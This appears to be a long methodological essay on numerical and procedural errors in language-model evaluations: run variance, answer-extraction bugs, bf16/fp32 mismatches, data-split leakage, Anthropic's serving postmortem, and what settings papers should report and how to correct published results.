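When a model works as an agent, its scores can vary enough between runs to hide a two-point difference between methods. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software-engineering tasks and found that the standard deviation of a single run's score exceeded 1.5 points, even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). If two methods each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by at least two points about a third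 of the time. A researcher would need about nine runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement.

Repeated runs can't reveal a defect in the test itself. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. For example, some tasks rejected valid solutions or relied on outside software that had changed. Fixing the defects raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but left the ranking of 19 agents almost the same.

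### Reading the answers

A scaffold is a program that wraps a model, for instance by splitting a task into parts or having the model criticise its own answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how scaffolds affect the safety scores of six models. To check whether the main results depended on arbitrary decisions, Gringras recalculated them under many combinations of analysis choices, a method called a specification curve. The main curve had 18 combinations, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers, and a broader curve had 384.

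A side test of commercial agent frameworks contained a scoring error that neither curve revealed. CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK appeared to differ by 48 points on multiple-choice questions about AI. The scoring program looked for a standalone capital letter, so when an answer began "I can determine that", it recorded the choice as "I" and marked it wrong. This mainly affected the OpenAI framework, whose answers averaged 765 characters, while CrewAI's were typically a single letter.

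Gringras read the raw answers next to their scores and found that the program was misreading answer letters. When Gringras restricted the program to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points, and the remaining gap came from the formatting of the answers. The original error was large enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks. Later choices, such as which models to include, can't correct a misread letter.

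Researchers found another error by reading the prompts for a test of social bias. The program had left out the answer options, including the one saying that the question can't be answered from the information given, which is often the unbiased answer. As a result, no model chose that option in any framework, and the frameworks appeared to make models much more biased.

The first error did not affect the main study because its program accepted only valid letters. The program also took the last valid letter in an answer instead of the first. Taking the last letter raised Llama 4's accuracy on the bias test from 76.7% to 93.0%, because that model often discusses several options before choosing one.

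Checking which model and prompt produced each answer also helps. Gringras excluded 2,000 answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, and 66 GPT-5.2 answers stored with the wrong prompt. Reading the answers might not have revealed either problem.

### Comparing with a reference program and with fp32

Researchers can't tell whether a logit or gradient is correct by looking at it, so they compare it with the output of a program they trust. Hugging Face found the difference between the two versions of Adam by matching the first two epochs of training to OpenAI's. Comparing logits for a fixed text is often more informative than comparing generated texts, because one harmless rounding difference can change everything a model writes afterwards.

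The two programs have to report the same quantity. Many generators use a setting called top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together make up, for example, 90% of the probability. A token with a probability of 0.45 before this cut has a probability of 0.50 after it. A researcher who compares one program's figure from before the cut with the other's from after it will find an 11% gap that rounding did not cause.

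*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats sampling and reporting settings as a cause of mismatch separate from the engine's arithmetic. Qi and colleagues turned off top-p sampling before comparing their generator with a training program. They generated 32 answers to each question, then recomputed the token probabilities in the training program in both bf16 and fp16. Because the text and weights stayed the same, this measured the effect of the number format without any training.

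If the programs still disagree, researchers can recompute a small sample in fp32 to see whether rounding is responsible. Zhu used this check to find that an amount of interference that seemed constant was mostly rounding error. But switching to fp32 can also change which kernel runs and the order in which it adds numbers, so the check doesn't identify the exact source of the disagreement.

*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) explains that two programs can also use the same format but round at different points. Suppose one operation produces 1.003 and the next subtracts 1. If the program rounds the intermediate result to bf16, it gets 1.0 and then 0. If it keeps the intermediate result in fp32 and rounds only at the end, it gets about 0.003. Researchers could accurately describe both programs as using bf16, so to find a difference like this, they have to compare the intermediate results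 one operation at a time.

Agreement with fp32 rules out only rounding. A program with the wrong formula gives nearly the same wrong answer at every precision.

### Changing a suspected constant

If researchers suspect that an epsilon or a threshold affects a result, they can rerun the experiment with a value ten times larger and one ten times smaller. If the conclusion holds for both, it does not depend on the exact choice. A bigger change might still matter, as it did for Adam's epsilon in language-model training.

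If a result stays exactly the same when a setting is changed, the program may be ignoring the setting. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to detect unsafe combinations of photographs and requests. When they moved a probe from one benchmark to another, they tried two ways of rescaling its scores, and both gave the same results as no rescaling, to four decimal places. The program had applied the same rescaling to the scores and to the threshold, so no score could move from one side of the threshold to the other.

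The same approach can show how high a time or memory limit needs to be. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they should need, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, which reduces measurement noise.

### Controls that should find nothing

One kind of control leaves out the information that is supposed to cause an effect. If the effect still appears, something else is producing it. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a length-matched placeholder that contained no request, and it still moved the image activations.

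Another control in the same study predicted labels using only the size of each image file in bytes. File size has nothing to do with whether a scene is dangerous, yet this control was 100% accurate on test examples from MSSBench, a public safety benchmark. Each photograph in MSSBench appears with several requests and always has the same label. The researchers had divided the data by the text of the request, so the same photograph could be in both the training set and the test set. This affected 58.5% of the examples, and a probe could do well on them by recognising the photograph.

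They divided the data by photograph instead. The table shows how this affected a comparison of two ways to detect unsafe requests on Qwen3-VL-8B. One applies a probe to activations the model has already computed, which takes little extra compute, and the other runs the model a second time with a safety prompt.

| Unsafe examples detected in MSSBench | Data divided by request | Data divided by photograph |
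|---|---|---|
| Probe | 88.0% | 29.9% |
| Second run with a safety prompt | 76.1% | 55.8% |

This reversed the conclusion about which method works better for that model. On SmolVLM2-2.2B, the smaller model, the probe stayed ahead with both divisions.

A check can also be faulty. Before any analysis, Zhang and colleagues' software tests whether each row of saved activations belongs to the right example. It then runs the same test on a deliberately scrambled copy, which the test must reject. The test accepted all 12 real files and rejected all 12 scrambled ones. An earlier version had wrongly rejected correctly ordered files.

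### A bug that reversed the central conclusion

The most laborious check is to write a second program from scratch. Zhang and colleagues did this for every key quantity in their study. Their second program for dividing the data into training, calibration and test sets produced a different split from the first.

The data consisted of comparisons, each with one harmless and one harmful example. The software stored the assignments to the three sets in two lists, one with an entry for each comparison and the other, twice as long, with an entry for each example. Several scripts matched the comparisons with the longer list, using a function that pairs two lists in order and stops without warning when the shorter one ends.

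Suppose the first four comparisons belong to the training, test, training and calibration sets. The longer list then begins training, training, test, test, and the scripts assign the comparisons as follows:

| Comparison | Correct set | Set used by the faulty scripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | Training |
| 2 | Test | Training |
| 3 | Training | Test |
| 4 | Calibration | Test |

The bug changed the figures only modestly but reversed what was then the study's central conclusion. The faulty tables supported the claim that the low-compute probe beat the second run with a safety prompt on every benchmark. In the corrected tables, with the data still divided by request, the second run detected 60.2% of unsafe examples on the VSCBench benchmark with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 51.6% for the probe. The researchers had kept the old tables, so they could trace the reversal to the bug.

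This was an indexing error, not a rounding error, so rerunning the scripts or switching them to fp32 would have left the comparisons in the wrong sets.

Another indexing error in the study looked like a numerical error at first. Two programs extracted activations for the same examples, and the results differed by as much as 370, although their cosine similarity was above 0.99. The researchers suspected batching, so they extracted activations for 64 examples individually and in three different groupings. The activations were identical in every case. The researchers then found that one program had saved almost every row under the wrong example and layer. Activations from different examples can point in nearly the same direction, so the high similarity was not evidence that the rows matched.

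Both bugs came to light because two programs gave different results. Comparing programs would not have revealed the problem with repeated photographs, because any program that correctly followed the plan to divide the data by request would have had it too.

### A precision error in Anthropic's service

AI companies have to find numerical errors in systems that serve many users on several kinds of hardware. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described three overlapping bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. One sent requests to the wrong type of server. Another, a faulty configuration, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third began with a mismatch between bf16 and fp32 and affected how the software selected each token.

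In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude's models occasionally dropped the most likely next token at temperature 0, when the program should always choose it, and they added a workaround. The models computed the probabilities of the next token in bf16, but on TPUs, Google's AI chips, the compiler could carry out some of the later operations in fp32, which is faster on that hardware. Two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token therefore sometimes disagreed, and that token could drop out of consideration.

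In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic's usual evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the problems occurred.

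User reports prompted the investigation. The token-selection bug was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated it in a short test program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. This small reference comparison could detect the error directly because it checked the selected tokens instead of the quality of a finished answer.

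Anthropic reversed the change on the affected models, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and moved more of the token-selection operations to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also said it would develop evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Tests before release can miss a bug that appears only with the live service's batch sizes and hardware.

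## What to report, and how to correct a published result

Researchers need to know the settings behind someone else's result to check it, but papers often leave them out. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of papers that ran language models locally. Only about 36% of those that released no code named the inference engine.

### A short reporting list

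Seven items would cover most of the numerical details known to change results:

- **Number formats of the weights, the arithmetic and the final logits.** "We used bf16" might refer only to the weights or to the arithmetic too, which made a large difference for Pythia-70M.
- **The value and position of every epsilon.** When the data are nearly constant, the same epsilon has a much larger effect inside a square root than outside it.
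- **What each average is divided by.** Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, report two perplexities for Llama-2-7B from the same total loss: 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word.
- **The inference engine, its version, the batch size and the hardware.** Settings within the engine matter too. When Verma changed only the attention software in one engine, the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts.
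- **Seeds and repeats, with training runs and test runs counted separately.** Identical scores from repeated tests of one trained model don't show how much a second training run would differ.
- **The exact judge prompt, or the rule that extracts answers.** Verma scored one fixed set of answers to GSM8K with three extraction rules, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.
- **The code commit**, which identifies one exact version of the code. Readers can then look up details that the paper omits.

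Researchers who use a model through a company's service can't see most of these settings. They can still report the exact model identifier and the date and time of the run. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software-engineering research, recommends reporting these details. The date matters because a company can change the software behind a model's name.

A study in which models write long answers should also report the token limit and how many answers reached it. Verma found that Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% on GSM8K with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, but 51.6% with a limit of 256, which cut off 59% of its answers.

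### An invented refusal comparison

The figures in this example are invented. A lab trains the same model three times with each of two methods, A and B. It gives every trained model 1,000 harmful requests, and a judge model labels each reply as a refusal, an answer or unreadable.

The lab wants to know whether method A produces more refusals. Training runs with the same method differ by up to 2 points, so the lab decides in advance to count only a lead of more than 2 points. It publishes this record:

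| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number formats | bf16 weights and arithmetic, fp32 final logits |
| Epsilon | 10⁻⁴, added to the standard deviation of each group's rewards in training |
| Denominator | All 1,000 requests; an unreadable reply does not count as a refusal |
| Engine and hardware | vLLM 0.11.0, batch size 16, one H100 GPU |
| Seeds and repeats | Three training seeds per method, one greedy test run each |
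| Judge | Model identifier, date of the run and full prompt, in a published file |
| Code | Commit 4e1b7c2 |

The lab then changes one setting at a time. The table gives averages over the three seeds.

| Setting changed | Refusals, A | Refusals, B | A's lead (points) | Does the conclusion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | Yes |
| All arithmetic in fp32 | 90.8% | 86.6% | 4.2 | Yes |
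| Batch size of 1 | 91.1% | 86.4% | 4.7 | Yes |
| Second wording of the judge prompt | 87.2% | 83.9% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Training epsilon of 10⁻⁶ | 90.1% | 87.0% | 3.1 | Yes |
| Unreadable replies excluded | 91.9% | 92.0% | −0.1 | No |

The last row differs because an average of 60 of method B's replies were unreadable, compared with 10 of method A's. Excluding them gives 910 refusals out of 990 for A and 865 out of 940 for B.

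The last row takes only one division per model, while the epsilon row takes six new training runs. Changing one setting at a time can miss combinations that matter, but testing every combination of these five changes would take 32 rows. A reasonable compromise is to combine only the changes that need no retraining.

### Wording a result that depends on a setting

The lab could write: "When we count unreadable replies as failures to refuse, method A's refusal rate on these 1,000 requests is 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points higher than method B's. When we exclude them, the two rates are equal." Readers can then see which setting matters, which they couldn't learn from "Method A is safer, though results vary somewhat with the settings."

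Verma similarly recommends treating a result as "a sentence, not a scalar", so that the model and test conditions stay attached to the figure.

If the lab published only its largest lead, 4.7 points, the figure would be accurate for a batch size of 1, but readers would not know that another reasonable choice removes the lead. A second lab that excluded unreadable replies might report a failed replication even if its models had behaved exactly the same way. Publishing the range, with the settings that produced each end, would prevent this misunderstanding.

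Such a range covers only the settings the lab tried. It is not a confidence interval, because it leaves out the uncertainty from using these 1,000 requests instead of others. Adding an unreasonable setting would widen the range without making it more informative, so the lab should justify each row and, if possible, choose the rows before seeing the results.

Some positions in a ranking can also be more reliable than others. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how consistently they described the structure of the same prompts, then repeatedly resampled the prompts. The bottom two models kept their places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, each of the top two in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Sarkar concludes that the ranking reliably identifies the worst model but not the best.

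### A published sensitivity analysis

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, tested how well eight language models extract information from air traffic controllers' instructions. The usual measure, F1, gives a runway number the same weight as any other detail. Chang and colleagues propose a score that falls sharply when a model misses something important. For each action in an instruction, it is

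exp( Σ wᵢ ln(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ ),

where wᵢ is the importance of detail i, and mᵢ is 1 if the model extracted it correctly and 0 if not. The epsilon is 10⁻⁵. The main finding is that F1 makes models look more reliable than they are. GPT-5.4, for example, has an F1 of 0.737 but scores 0.541 on the new measure.

The appendix tests four of the choices behind the score.

| Choice varied | Effect on the ranking of the eight models |
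|---|---|
| Epsilon, across four orders of magnitude | None reported, but no figures given |
| Weights: all equal, or the most important ones changed by 20% | None |
| Required details: without conditions such as "after passing RIVER", or only the core ones | Two neighbouring pairs swap |
| Penalty: exponential instead of geometric | One neighbouring pair swaps |

GPT-4o mini and qwen-plus swap ranks when the penalty changes, although Chang and colleagues call the rankings under the two penalties "consistent". Qwen-plus leads by 0.343 to 0.338 under the geometric penalty and trails by 0.393 to 0.408 under the exponential one. The two models have close scores, and the swap doesn't affect the main finding.

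The epsilon result is harder to accept. The paper reports that changing epsilon left the scores the same at the precision printed, but its own formula gives different scores. In one worked example, a model misses only a radio frequency, which carries a sixth of the total weight. Its score is then about ε to the power of 1/6, which is 0.15 with an epsilon of 10⁻⁵ and 0.32 with 10⁻³. The ranking may well be stable, but readers can't check this without the scores for each epsilon.

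These tests also focus on the ranking, but the main finding is the gap between F1 and the new score. When the score requires only core details, GPT-5.4 scores 0.737, the same as its F1. Two other models score higher than their F1, and the remaining five still score lower. The comparison is imperfect because F1 still counts the details that the shorter list drops. The stricter list also has a good justification, since a pilot who misses "after passing RIVER" may climb too early. Even so, with a column showing whether the gap remained, readers could have seen that for the strongest models the gap depends largely on which details the score requires.

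### Correcting a published figure

Suppose the lab in the invented example publishes its result. The last row of its sensitivity table later prompts someone to read the unreadable replies. Many turn out to be refusals that the scoring program failed to recognise. The lab's correction, also invented, starts with the old and new figures side by side:

| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, method A | 91.0% | 91.2% |
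| Refusals, method B | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| A's lead | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Conclusion | A refuses more | No clear difference |

The rest of the notice needs only a few lines:

- **Date:** 3 November 2026.
- **Cause:** The program recognised the judge's label "refusal" but not "REFUSAL". On average, it misread 2 refusals by A and 32 by B.
- **Affected claims:** The claim that method A refuses more no longer holds. The results on ordinary maths problems still hold, because a different program scored them.
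- **Earlier version:** The original tables remain online, marked as superseded, with a link to the corrected tables and the commit that fixed the program.

Method A still ranks first, but its lead of 1.5 points is within the variation between training runs. The correction is therefore a reversal, and a notice saying only that the ranking is unchanged would mislead readers. The lab also has to recalculate every row of the sensitivity table.

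METR's dated correction of its time horizons also explained what caused the change and how large it was. Keeping the old tables matters because other researchers may have used them. If the tables are still available, a reader who finds a different figure in a later paper can see where it came from.

Batzner and colleagues propose a similar procedure for a public database of evaluation results, also called *Every Eval Ever*. Nobody edits a record after the database accepts it. A correction is a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. A record based on faulty data stays in the database with a retraction mark and a brief reason. When Batzner and colleagues published the proposal, nobody had yet disputed a record, so the procedure was untested.

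### What existing standards require

Three existing standards cover parts of the reporting list. The NeurIPS conference has a checklist for authors and rejects papers submitted without it. STREAM is a standard for the safety reports that developers publish with new models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents its first version, which is for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The *Every Eval Ever* database has a schema, a fixed set of fields for describing a result.

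| Detail | NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | STREAM, version 1 | *Every Eval Ever*, schema 0.2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | Not named | Not named | No field of its own |
| Epsilon | Not named | Not named | No field of its own |
| Denominator | Not named | Scoring details that readers might not expect | Can go in the metric's settings |
| Inference engine | Not named | Not named | Optional field |
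| Batch size | Not named | Not named | No field of its own |
| Repeats and uncertainty | Error bars and what they measure | Number of runs and an uncertainty measure | Optional fields |
| Judge prompt | Not named | An example, for full credit | Optional field |

Some broader requirements could cover the missing details. NeurIPS asks for hyperparameters, the type of processor, and the exact command and software environment. An epsilon is a hyperparameter, and a complete environment would include the engine. But an author could reasonably answer "yes" to these questions without mentioning the number format. Authors can also answer "no" with a reason, and they don't have to release code.

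For full credit under STREAM, a report must describe any scoring detail that could meaningfully change the result, and either give results under other test conditions or explain why there are none. The report can give an example judge prompt with parts removed, because some prompts contain dangerous information. In that case, an independent body could check the full prompt privately, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for other sensitive details.

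The *Every Eval Ever* schema has a general-purpose field where contributors could record an epsilon or a number format. But they might describe the same setting in different ways, which would make it hard to search for. A few dedicated fields for these settings would fix this.

### Long checklists and automatic records

One objection to adding more items is that people don't read long checklists. Authors may tick the boxes without checking, and reviewers may skip the checklist. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers often prepare safety reports under intense time pressure, so each new question takes time away from checking the results.

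Software can do much of this reporting by publishing the settings file with the results. Batzner and colleagues provide programs that convert the logs of three common evaluation tools into their database's format. Logs from one of these tools, Inspect AI, already include software versions and generation settings, so authors don't have to copy them by hand.

These programs can only copy what the original source recorded. In 98% of the database's rows, the service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown, and most of the rows come from papers. Settings files can also be wrong. LeRobot, the robotics library, accepted an fp32 setting without applying it, so a published copy of the settings would have given the wrong format. Reading the format from the weights and logits at run time would be more reliable. The code commit is still needed to identify constants written directly into the code.

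Publishing individual answers lets readers find some errors even when the settings weren't reported. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the new answers with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new runs produced text and scored slightly above zero. A reader who saw only the average score would have concluded that the model was very weak, not that the software running it was faulty.

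The full record can therefore go in a separate file, which few people will open unless a result looks wrong. The paper needs only the seven items and the sensitivity table. Researchers still have to build that table themselves, because software can't decide which alternative settings are reasonable or whether the conclusion holds under them.
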